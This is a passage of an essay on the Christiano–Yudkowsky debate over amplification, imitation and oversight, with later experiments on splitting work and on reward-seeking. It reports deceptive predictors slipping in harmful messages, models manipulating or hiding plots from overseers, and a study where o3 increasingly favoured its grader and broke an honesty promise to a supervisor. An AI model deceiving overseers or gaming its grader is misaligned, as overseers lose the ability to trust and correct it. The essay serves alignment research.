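Christiano disagreed about how exact the training had to be. He wanted the model to stay very far from doing anything irreversible, which might be much easier to learn than exactly what people want. He also proposed to keep training it on the strange inputs the system itself generated. A commenter objected that avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision in a large task such as preventing nuclear war, and that many small decisions could go wrong together for the same reason. Christiano conceded that he had spoken carelessly and that nobody could separate out the risk of catastrophe in this way. He was trying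 to prevent a narrower class of failures, in which the AI is no longer trying to do the right thing.

These replies address the claim that the scheme requires a superintelligence at the start. But the scheme still requires gradient descent to produce an aligned first model, and its makers need some way to know that the model is aligned.

### Weird recursion

Yudkowsky also doubted that "weird recursion", his term for a long series of small steps, could achieve something nobody knew how to do directly. He argued that nobody builds an aeroplane by making birds, combining them into a platform that can lift more than one bird, and then combining platforms into larger ones. Someone who understands aerodynamics can build the aeroplane without the platforms, which would not help anyone else. He was equally sceptical that voters could get rid of exploitative politicians by electing representatives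 only slightly smarter than themselves, who would elect slightly smarter ones, and so on up to the national government.

His other illustration came from Slate Star Codex's *Five Planets In Search Of A Sci-Fi Story* (2014). On the planet K'th'ranga V, priest-kings move to an island and live as if in the Bronze Age to keep their minds pure. They still rule the modern mainland but can't understand its problems, so they fill a chain of islands with ten societies, each slightly more advanced than the last. Every question from the mainland passes down the chain to the priest-kings. By the time a question about global warming reaches them, it may be about whether to propitiate the Coal Spirit. Their answer then travels back up. Eventually the planet builds a superintelligence, which consults a slightly less powerful one, which consults another, until the question reaches the mainlanders and then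 the islands.

Each society can talk to its neighbours, but that does not ensure that the priest-kings understand what they are deciding. It is reasonable to have the same worry about the person at the root of an amplification scheme. But each island in the story is less advanced than the society it advises, while each overseer in Christiano's proposal is supposed to be more capable than the model it trains. The story is a good guide to what happens if amplification fails to produce a more capable overseer, but it gives no reason to expect that failure.

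In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky gave the more technical example of a network that plays Go somewhat better when it runs for longer. Engineers train a second network to reproduce the first one's internal state after 100 steps, then run on from that state for another 200 steps and train again on the result. If the original network would eventually stop improving, however long it ran, this procedure cannot get past that point, because the network gets no outside information about which moves win. Amplification therefore works only if the original system could become very capable given enough time. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but thought people would eventually reach good enough answers.

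He conceded even more in his reply to Yudkowsky on the FAQ. He said that any safe way of doing amplification could probably also be used to build a safe AI without it, although that AI would need a very large amount of computation. He called this "a great reason to think that amplification will be hard". But he compared amplification to the training of AlphaGo Zero, which makes practical use of a search that would play perfect Go with unlimited computation.

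So recursion can be useful by making a known but impractical method practical. In the example of the town's water plants, six rounds of amplification without any losses would give the engineer the equivalent of 1,111,111 hours of thought, or about 127 years without sleep. A town that needed an answer this week could not use that much thought directly, even if it knew how to organise it, but a distilled model might help. Yudkowsky's aeroplane argument is strongest where nobody has a safe method even with unlimited resources, and Christiano had not shown that he had one. He suspected that this accounted for half of their disagreement, and that the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could give a worst-case guarantee.

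### Checking the reasoning step by step

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about oversight. As he understood the plan, a person or a trained group would check that each step of an AI's reasoning seemed intelligent, aligned and corrigible. He called finding steps that could be checked in this way "literally isomorphic" to building an aligned AGI, because anyone who knew which properties of single steps would add up to an intelligent and aligned system could use that knowledge to build the system directly. He did not claim that this was impossible, or even that it would take longer than six months.

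He thought people underestimated how hard the checking was because they imagined reasoning as something written or spoken, when much of human intelligence is neither. Someone who can discuss Go but can't learn from playing it lacks an important part of general intelligence. An overseer would therefore have to check steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", and it is hard to see what a person could look for there.

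A reader of the MIRI exchange reached much the same conclusion by a different argument. The reader argued that if the members of a group do their jobs, their own alignment hardly matters, and safety depends on how their work is combined. Finding a safe way to combine it seemed to the reader as hard as the original alignment problem. Christiano agreed that in one important case, where the group searches for a creative solution, his approach only reduced the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely evaluating proposed solutions. That can still be progress, since evaluating a solution may be easier than finding one, but it does not make the evaluation secure.

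Christiano accepted that anyone who could do what Yudkowsky described would have solved alignment, but denied that they could then simply build a useful AI. They might be able to tell which ways of thinking were safe without knowing which were effective, and end up with something safe but very inefficient.

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had misread the proposal. The overseer would judge what the model did, and would look inside it mainly to judge its actions better or to find dangerous situations. Christiano hoped that explaining how an action would cause a catastrophe would not be much harder for a model than learning how to cause one. That would be a smaller job than certifying every thought. But he admitted that it had hard steps, especially interpreting the AI's complicated picture of the world. Zhu's FAQ, under *What are the current major open problems in Paul's agenda?*, describes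 understanding the inner workings of neural networks as a broad open question in machine learning. If Christiano's narrower version of inspection is enough, Yudkowsky goes too far in equating inspection with the whole alignment problem, but in 2018 nobody could do the narrower version either.

### The cryptographic library

Yudkowsky expected all this to involve a great deal of what he called "Project Chaos and Software Despair", far more than the six months of extra work he understood Christiano to be allowing for. He wrote that in a world where the scheme went smoothly, generative adversarial networks (GANs) would have worked more or less the first time and become stable within six months. GANs pair a network that produces imitations with another that tries to spot them. Christiano replied that GANs had worked more or less the first time. Ian Goodfellow, who invented them, has said that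 he thought of them over drinks and had them working the same night. Christiano acknowledged that GANs were unstable, but thought they were unstable in just the ways one would expect on paper.

He was happy to do a lot of tinkering, including experiments on small systems that could fail without causing a catastrophe. But as AI became more powerful, he wanted the extra effort on alignment to stay small compared with the effort of building the AI, and to happen alongside it.

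Christiano compared his aim to writing a cryptography library. The programmers have trouble getting it to work at all, and again the first few times they scale it up. Once it works, users respond to faster computers by running the same algorithms with a larger security parameter, such as the length of a secret key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so if eavesdroppers' computers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits are enough to compensate. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was in effect insisting that stronger eavesdroppers would always mean a lot of extra work.

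The analogy shows that some safety problems can be solved once and then scaled with little extra effort, but not that alignment is one of them. A longer key protects against an eavesdropper who makes more guesses, but it may not protect against one who discovers a better method than guessing. A more intelligent AI might well find new ways to deceive its overseer, not just try more of the old ones. In Christiano's scheme, the nearest equivalent to a longer key is a larger or stronger group of overseers. For the analogy to hold, the group's ability to detect deception would have to keep pace with the AI's ability to invent it.

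Christiano roughly estimated a more than one-in-three chance that alignment was the sort of task that scales well, and took Yudkowsky to be giving more than a 90% chance that it wasn't. Christiano's own estimate is compatible with thinking that alignment probably won't scale well, and he took that possibility seriously enough to be interested in institutions that could keep up a lot of ad hoc safety work as AI advanced. He wrote that even if Yudkowsky convinced him completely on this point, he would still be "pretty far" from thinking that MIRI's public position was the right response.

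## Whether many short-lived reasoners can add up to a trustworthy expert

A group of weak reasoners can oversee a stronger one only if the group can do work that none of its members could do alone. Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that such a group could not get past. In the critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky answered with the example of a group of clever people who each live for one day. Each starts out knowing only arithmetic and by evening can just about understand algebra. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

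Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope of a network's error, which shows the direction the error falls fastest. Hessian-free optimisation also uses the curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes. It does this without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian), which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, which he knew was already obsolete, because he could think of no everyday metaphor for it. People can grasp a second derivative by thinking about acceleration, but he doubted that any such metaphor would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone in the group would have to invent it, and none of them knows calculus. He also understood that Christiano's starting agents would be less intelligent than an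 average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever invent fire or the wheel.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano to say what the group would look like before distillation. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of whom understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the room as a whole carries on a conversation in Chinese. Searle used the story to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese even though the man did not. He used the story to point out instead that if the room orders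 a meal, the man cannot make it order the food he likes.

Good people in a large bureaucracy may be just as powerless. People can act on their good intentions only where they understand what they are doing. Someone who passes along one piece of a design that uses Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the design will do good or harm, so permission to depart from the rules would help them little.

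This leaves Christiano with a dilemma. If the members do only what they understand, they may never get as far as the calculus. If they get there by following instructions they don't understand, they are running an AGI by hand, and their goodness does nothing to restrain it. Yudkowsky compared each member to "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine", a simple device that can carry out any computation. He also expected that if the group searched for whatever its members approve of, a search much cleverer than the members would find ways to manipulate them.

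Christiano agreed that well-meaning members can carry out harmful optimisation, and that the scheme is then "back to square one", because his inductive argument needs a group that becomes more capable without such optimisation. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up cognitive work, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. He could not run Yudkowsky's example itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected people to manage tasks that looked even harder to him.

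In the comments on the exchange, Christiano explained that calculus did not worry him because people can write formal knowledge down and divide it among themselves. On his view, a mathematician's intuition is a fast way to reach conclusions that people could reach slowly with formal rules, and the group does not need to be fast. He also raised the problem that people who apply rules without understanding them might adopt a theory that is itself a scheming mind, and they would see only that it predicts well. He answered that such a theory would have to contain thoughts about how to subvert the group, and that the group could catch it if the job of understanding those thoughts can also be split up. That assumption is narrower than the one Yudkowsky's example requires, since the group only has to recognise a plot, but it is still an assumption about what people can split up.

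### A week each or ten minutes each

To put the dilemma another way, Zhu supposed that a competent scientist would need at least a year of reasoning to work out how to upload a human mind to a computer. He thought short-lived people could do that reasoning only by becoming "human transistors", parts of a machine whose thoughts none of them can follow. Christiano asked whether Zhu really believed that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist working for a year.

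Zhu found it plausible that large teams of scientists working for one week each, with about 1,900 years of thought between them, could safely reproduce any intellectual progress that humans have made. He was more sceptical about a trillion scientists working for ten minutes each, although they would put in about 19 million years of thought. He doubted that even ten million ten-minute scientists, with 190 years of thought between them, could replace a single scientist working for a week, unless they acted like transistors.

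Zhu argued that a week differs from ten minutes because it gives a newcomer time to catch up. Someone who needs a day or two to absorb what earlier scientists found still has most of the week for new work, but ten minutes is too short even to read the notes. With only ten minutes each, nobody understands the whole of the current theory, and the thinking happens in the pattern of messages. Zhu did not insist that ten minutes was the threshold, but he was more confident that two minutes would be too short.

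Christiano replied that the group can divide the knowledge as well as the labour. One person might be responsible for constraint A on a theory and another for constraint B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies A and B" without knowing what either constraint is. He asked Zhu what one person can do with knowledge that such a group cannot. He suggested one possible answer himself, crediting Wei Dai: someone may have learned a skill from experience that they can use but not explain. Nobody can extract such a skill by asking short questions, so the group would have to learn it again from data. Translation seems to be an example, and according to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Christiano expected that the group would at some point have to rely on brute statistical regularities to translate.

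Another reader suspected that the most interesting scientific problems involve too much connected detail to pass from one person to the next. A scientist might spend the whole week digesting the earlier work, then be replaced by another who did the same. Christiano planned to spread the detail over many people, and he said it was an open question whether that would work.

### Two billion years of reflection

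Zhu's FAQ also has an argument that a fairly ordinary reasoner could get anywhere with enough time. It starts from the claim that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. The example is Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone 20 points lower needs 100 years to make the progress that the cleverer person makes in one. Three such steps lead down to an IQ of 120, and the time required is

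2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

The size of this number is not a serious objection. Two billion years is about 730 billion one-day lives, and a thirteen-level tree in which each person can ask ten questions has more people than that.

The premises are harder to accept. Multiplying by 100 at each step assumes that extra time can always make up for lower ability, which is much of what Yudkowsky disputed. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano himself thought that chimpanzees fall below a threshold of ability under which extra time isn't enough, but that most humans above some level of intelligence do not. There may be another threshold for people who have only a day to learn. Each of Yudkowsky's agents has to start by learning arithmetic, whereas someone who reflects for two billion years can keep what they learned in the first thousand.

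The FAQ addresses this difficulty by considering how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. Zhu thought it would be hard for weak HCH, the plain tree of questions and answers, but possible for strong HCH, whose members store accumulated knowledge in a shared external memory. The people would serve a higher-level system "much like ants in an ant colony", though Zhu was still somewhat confused about the details. The comparison comes close to accepting the second half of Yudkowsky's dilemma, because an ant doesn't know what the colony is doing. Christiano's own list of open problems still included whether a group can split up every important task without building an AGI out of human transistors.

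### What happened when people tried it

In 2018 Christiano predicted that good demonstrations would come within a year or two, with tasks like designing Hessian-free optimisation in mind. He thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to split up such tasks without acting as human transistors. Demonstrations on hard tasks would be incomplete. A team might do some parts in the normal way, and a sceptic could then pick any of those parts and challenge the team to split it up in full.

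Two years later he reported slow progress on physics problems easier than the one Yudkowsky had set. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. He invited the reader who had asked about it to check again after another year and to count any lack of improvement as further evidence.

Two sets of experiments from this period tested people directly. Ought (2018) described a web application called Mosaic, in which people split questions into trees of subquestions, and a looser project called Relay, which let participants choose how to divide the work. Ben Goldhaber, who led Relay, and Owain Evans later reported its results in *Solving math problems by relay*. In Relay, 103 programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and a working program. Each person had ten minutes with the notes and code left by earlier players. One person working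 alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a program that still had a mistake in a single line at the end. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

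These results fit Zhu's worry about catching up, but they are weak evidence against Christiano. Forty-eight hours over 40 puzzles is 72 minutes per puzzle, about what one person would have needed without handovers. The players had little practice, and Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. The players also worked in sequence, whereas Christiano's scheme arranges workers in a tree.

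Ought (2020) asked people to check a tree of arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations, while a second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be sound. A claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

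Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the group classified 69% of the claims correctly, and ten of the eleven claims it accepted were true. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought also chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and under three other settings accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. Always answering "false" would have scored 51%.

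The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under one setting, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one review, the quotations called some characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim that they were in high school. Remarks scattered through the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. Someone reading the whole review could easily put those remarks together, but nobody in the group was in a position to do so. A more serious form of the problem later appeared in work on debate, in arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate.

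### Splitting work among language models

By 2025 researchers could replace the short-lived people with calls to a language model, which makes very large groups affordable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

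A fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose each move. It saw the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and nothing else. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and it asked again until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

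1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

If the model errs once in a thousand moves, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The actual run finished without any errors.

This is the kind of voting that Christiano had proposed for reliability amplification, and it worked at an impressive scale. But the researchers wanted to test execution separately from insight, so they wrote the winning strategy into every prompt. Each call only had to follow the rules it was given, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. The result shows that many very limited calls can together follow instructions almost perfectly, but it leaves open whether they could have come up with those instructions.

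Voting also depends on errors varying from one attempt to the next. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a different puzzle, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places, and again supplied the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini, making one move per call, succeeded in 14% of its attempts with 11 pieces on each side and none with 12. Voting raised these figures to 76% and 16%. Most moves were easy, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time, and extra votes make the result worse on such moves. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

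Pushkin and Abbé got past these moves by having the model work out eight moves at a time whenever the votes disagreed, and by comparing overlapping forecasts. The success rate rose to 100% with 11 pieces and to 56% with 12. Having each call do more work succeeded where adding votes had not, much as Zhu would have expected scientists to do better with a week than with ten minutes.

How well teams perform also depends greatly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides into separate enquiries, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one model. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than one model, by 39% to 70%. Extra agents also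 tended to lower performance once a single model could solve more than about 45% of a task. Agents that worked independently multiplied errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams whose coordinator checked the work.

### Splitting the problem or thinking for longer

A team of models may do better than a single model simply because it usually does more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and teams the same number of tokens (short chunks of text) to reason with, on questions that required connecting several facts. A single model matched or beat five kinds of team at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 37.6% for a team that took the steps in order and 34.2% for one that worked on separate subtasks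 in parallel.

They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single model can see, and *M* a message that one agent writes on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The theorem compares ideal readers, however, and a real model may lose track of a long text. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those conditions, which are also the ones that Christiano had in mind, since he wanted groups for questions too large for any one member.

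An experiment in *L1* (2025) supports the same conclusion. For the same total number of tokens, one long chain of reasoning almost always beat a majority vote among several shorter ones.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that teams of model copies answered more accurately than a single copy. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% on its own on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. With up to about 20 times the computation, copies of it scored 68.7% by voting, 70.0% by debating, and 71.4% by repeatedly merging one another's answers. But every copy saw the whole question, so the gain came from pooling several attempts at the same problem and is not evidence that splitting a problem up helps.

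The most striking recent results came from teams whose members each worked for a long time. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new bound related to the conjecture. In another project, Claude found an attack on a proposed standard for digital signatures in about 60 hours. According to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the key idea came from two agents working together. Neither project tested a single agent with the same budget, so we can't tell how much dividing the work helped. Each copy also started with years' worth of mathematics from its training, so these teams are very different from Yudkowsky's people, who have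 only one day of algebra.

In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People can trust the proof although nobody understands it, because a simple program can check each line by fixed rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Christiano designed amplification for questions that have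 no such test, like whether an economic policy is wise.

On balance, recent evidence supports Yudkowsky's doubt that large numbers of weak reasoners would produce expertise. With equal resources, dividing a problem helps mainly when its parts are nearly independent or when someone has already supplied the method. Otherwise, the gains have come more from capable models that reason at length. No experiment tested anything like his example of one-day people, so none shows that they must fail.

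Christiano can accept most of this. Only the distilled model has to be competitive, so a single model can be more efficient than the group without undermining his scheme. The scheme does need a group that is better at finding faults in a model's work than the model is at hiding them. In Ought's experiment, which is still the closest to that task, the judges' most common mistake was to overlook missing evidence that a reader of the whole review could have noticed. If a model's strength lies in hours of connected reasoning, overseers who each see a small piece of that reasoning are likely to make the same mistake.

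## Whether imitating good people yields a good system

Almost every member of Christiano's group is a model imitating a person, so the group is only as trustworthy as the imitations are. Yudkowsky found the idea of copying people the most interesting part of the scheme. In the critique MIRI published, he wrote that an exact imitation of a human would have the same alignment properties as the human, unlike a system trained to maximise a human's approval. He considered Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably aligned, and was "pretty much okay" with somebody giving them the keys to the universe because he expected them to hand the keys back.

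### What exact imitation would avoid

Exact imitation appealed to Yudkowsky because it avoids the X-and-only-X problem. In his Rubik's Cube example, a team can train an AI on a simple score, such as how many moves its programs need to solve the cube. But a program that also sends phone signals can score just as well as one that doesn't. To tell them apart, the team would need a test for every harmful side effect a clever AI might come up with, and nobody knows how to write such a test.

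A team that doesn't care about side effects can start training as soon as it has the score, while a careful team has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky didn't think these problems were unsolvable, but he found it very plausible that they and similar difficulties would add two years to a project. That would use up even the longest lead he expected the first project to have over its rivals.

An exact copy of a human programmer would hide a transmitter in a program only if the programmer would, so nobody would have to list the possible side effects in advance.

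Christiano described the problem slightly differently, writing that training for X optimises a model only for X but is liable to produce a model that is itself trying to achieve Y, with actions that serve both. On this account, the phone signals come from the model's own aims, so a better test of cube-solving would not remove them. One reader of the exchange suggested choosing a better X, such as being a competent assistant that avoids catastrophes and accepts correction. Such an assistant would not hide a transmitter, because people would obviously disapprove. The reader admitted that most of the difficulty then lay in producing a model that really had this property, not just an approximation of it.

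### The imitation dilemma

Yudkowsky thought imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, is easier to build than one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that takes all the calculator's abilities on top of the person's own. By the same reasoning, an AI that could pass for a human under the closest questioning would probably be smarter than any human. A perfect imitation would be harder still, so he thought the scheme needed a superintelligence before it could begin.

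The safety of an inexact copy of a person depends on what kind of errors it makes. Yudkowsky thought a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller, and known to differ in no other way, would be nearly as safe as the original. He was much less confident in a copy whose outputs were only close to the original's by some numerical measure. Deleting "not" from a safety check hardly changes the text of a long program, but it can reverse what the program does. If the copy only has to be indistinguishable from the person to a human judge, it could do any harm that a human judge can't detect.

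Ordinary training controls how closely a model's outputs match its examples, or how well they satisfy a judge. It doesn't ensure that the remaining errors affect only the model's intelligence. Christiano did not rely on exact imitation to solve the X-and-only-X problem, so he avoids the half of the dilemma that requires a superintelligence at the start. But informed oversight and worst-case training must then provide the guarantee that exact imitation would have provided by itself.

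Errors in copying can also be systematic. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from its teacher through training data that seems unrelated to it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes teachers that each preferred a colour, including red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. These four teachers' students at first moved towards the whole group of reds. Later in training, a neighbouring shade sometimes overtook the teacher's own. This mistake hardly matters in itself, but in these cases more training did not correct it.

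Even an exact copy of a good person might not make a good system. Another reader, citing Yudkowsky's remark about the keys to the universe, asked why anyone needed to amplify Christiano's judgement if a copy of him would already be reasonably aligned. The reply was that good values would not enable the copy to judge whether people still had adequate control of their situation. A copy with only human-level reasoning could easily misjudge this in a world where other AI systems reasoned better.

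### Catching a dishonest predictor

Yudkowsky's figure of 14 million comparisons to expose dishonest predictors depends on how much they cheat. Suppose a predictor moves a small fraction ε of its probability from what people really write to harmful messages. To reduce its odds against an honest predictor by a factor of *K*, the project needs about

*n* ≈ ln(*K*) / ε

comparisons. Yudkowsky set ε at one in a million. *K* has to be a thousand to expose an ordinary dishonest predictor, and a million, which gives his figure of 14 million, to expose one whose lucky bets have gained it a thousandfold advantage. A predictor that gambles has about one chance in a thousand of being that lucky, so a pool of a million could contain roughly a thousand of them.

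The figure could be much worse, because the dishonest predictor chooses ε. In Yudkowsky's example it can tamper with a billion messages, so even if ε is one in a billion, there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful message gets through. If one message is enough to do serious damage, a thousandfold reduction alone takes 6.9 billion comparisons, far more than the millions Yudkowsky would allow.

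However, the formula assumes that the project learns only a little from each comparison. Christiano expected to need far fewer comparisons, and called finding a way to do this a tricky maths problem of a kind that researchers are good at. Yudkowsky added in a note that, after another five minutes' thought, he might see how to use fewer samples with GANs.

He expected this method to fail too if the imitations were imperfect. When the honest predictors are slightly wrong about what people write, a dishonest one can hide its tampering among ordinary errors. Christiano thought researchers could probably solve this problem as well, though he had already given up on large ensembles.

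### Squiggles and neutral optimisers

Without exact imitation or a pool of predictors, researchers have to train for the property they want and hope to get it. In his comments on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano repeatedly reasoned "We train for X and get X". Yudkowsky expected such training to produce something that mostly conformed to X, with some deviations.

Yudkowsky's model for a squiggle was the adversarial example. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph, even though the photograph still looks like the ones the classifier learned from. Yudkowsky did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove these errors. He would have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of GANs, a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively, but he didn't expect Goodfellow to solve the problem before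 somebody tried to build AGI with machine learning.

Squiggles matter more in a powerful system because such a system works by searching for unusual things. Most machine designs don't work, so any design that does is already unusual compared with a random one, and it may be strange in other ways too. A system that searches hard enough will keep giving its own components inputs unlike those in their training data, and some of those inputs will land on squiggles.

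Christiano offered a more ordinary explanation for adversarial examples. He guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. He also repeated his view that the model only had to stay well away from catastrophe, not match a complicated boundary exactly.

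Another reader doubted that training could even express the X that people want. The proposal was roughly to score each action separately, average the scores, and subtract a large penalty for the worst thing the model might ever do. But adding up fixed scores for separate actions can't capture how much a typing error matters in a program, since one wrong character can crash a program that has been correct so far but makes no difference in one that is already broken. Christiano answered that the overseer could score each action by the difference it makes given everything else the model does. He also pointed out that unaligned competitors might face similar difficulties.

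Yudkowsky also objected to the optimiser itself. He was willing to treat gradient descent as neutral, but argued that anything powerful enough to reproduce human-like thought from labelled examples is too powerful to presume neutral. Christiano asked whether he meant that gradient descent was neutral only because it was weak, or that it was neutral but might find a model that wasn't.

The difference matters because Christiano was nearly always talking about gradient descent. If the objection is only to the models that gradient descent finds, it restates the inner misalignment problem, which he accepted. If the objection is to any strong optimiser, it applies mainly to a later stage, when an AGI does the training instead of gradient descent.

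### What language models changed

Yudkowsky was fairly confident that nobody could train a powerful system by imitating human thoughts, because too much of human thinking is hidden. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called this plausible but not obvious. He put the chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI began to transform the world at something like 50-50, and thought that five years of progress in language models had raised it to that level. He also suggested that AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting people, even if language reveals only a little of human thought.

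This made imitation a more plausible way to build capable AI, but not necessarily good AI. In the same post, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a model trained on examples of what Christiano would do if he were trying to be nice would probably not learn to be nice in general. It would be more likely to eventually learn to imitate the physical process that produced the examples. If a tired person approved a bad answer during that process, the model would learn to predict the approval. Christiano expected such a model to keep copying human errors in new situations, where they could be catastrophic.

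Laboratories have since combined imitation with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A language model still begins by learning to predict text, most of it from the web, and then learns from worked examples. But *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning now on balance uses more computing power than text prediction. One recent model, Beam, learned to predict text on 6,144 processors for just under four weeks. Reinforcement learning then took four weeks on about 10,500 processors of the same type, or at least 1.7 times as much processor time. So imitation turned out to be essential, but developers did not find it competitive on its own.

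Imitation may still account for much of how a model behaves. A team at Google DeepMind took a version of Gemini that had only learned to predict text and trained it on the standard set of worked examples, skipping the later stages of training. The team was surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from text prediction and the worked examples, not from reinforcement learning. The team warned against assuming the same of other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to teach a model good habits by example, although the examples laboratories now use often come from other models.

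### Models that work for the grader

Reinforcement learning tests more directly whether training for X produces X. The scores usually come from an automated grader that rates the model's outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model whose goal is to do what the developers want behaves the same way as one whose goal is to satisfy the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model followed its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in Python and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. Neither way is better, so if each copy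 wrote loops the way it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

An earlier version of the test changed the model's beliefs about only one party, and it failed. A model told that the grader likes something may reasonably infer that users like it too. The researchers checked the improved version on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

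Højmark and colleagues then applied it to saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

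| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. The late model had broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty was what changed its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

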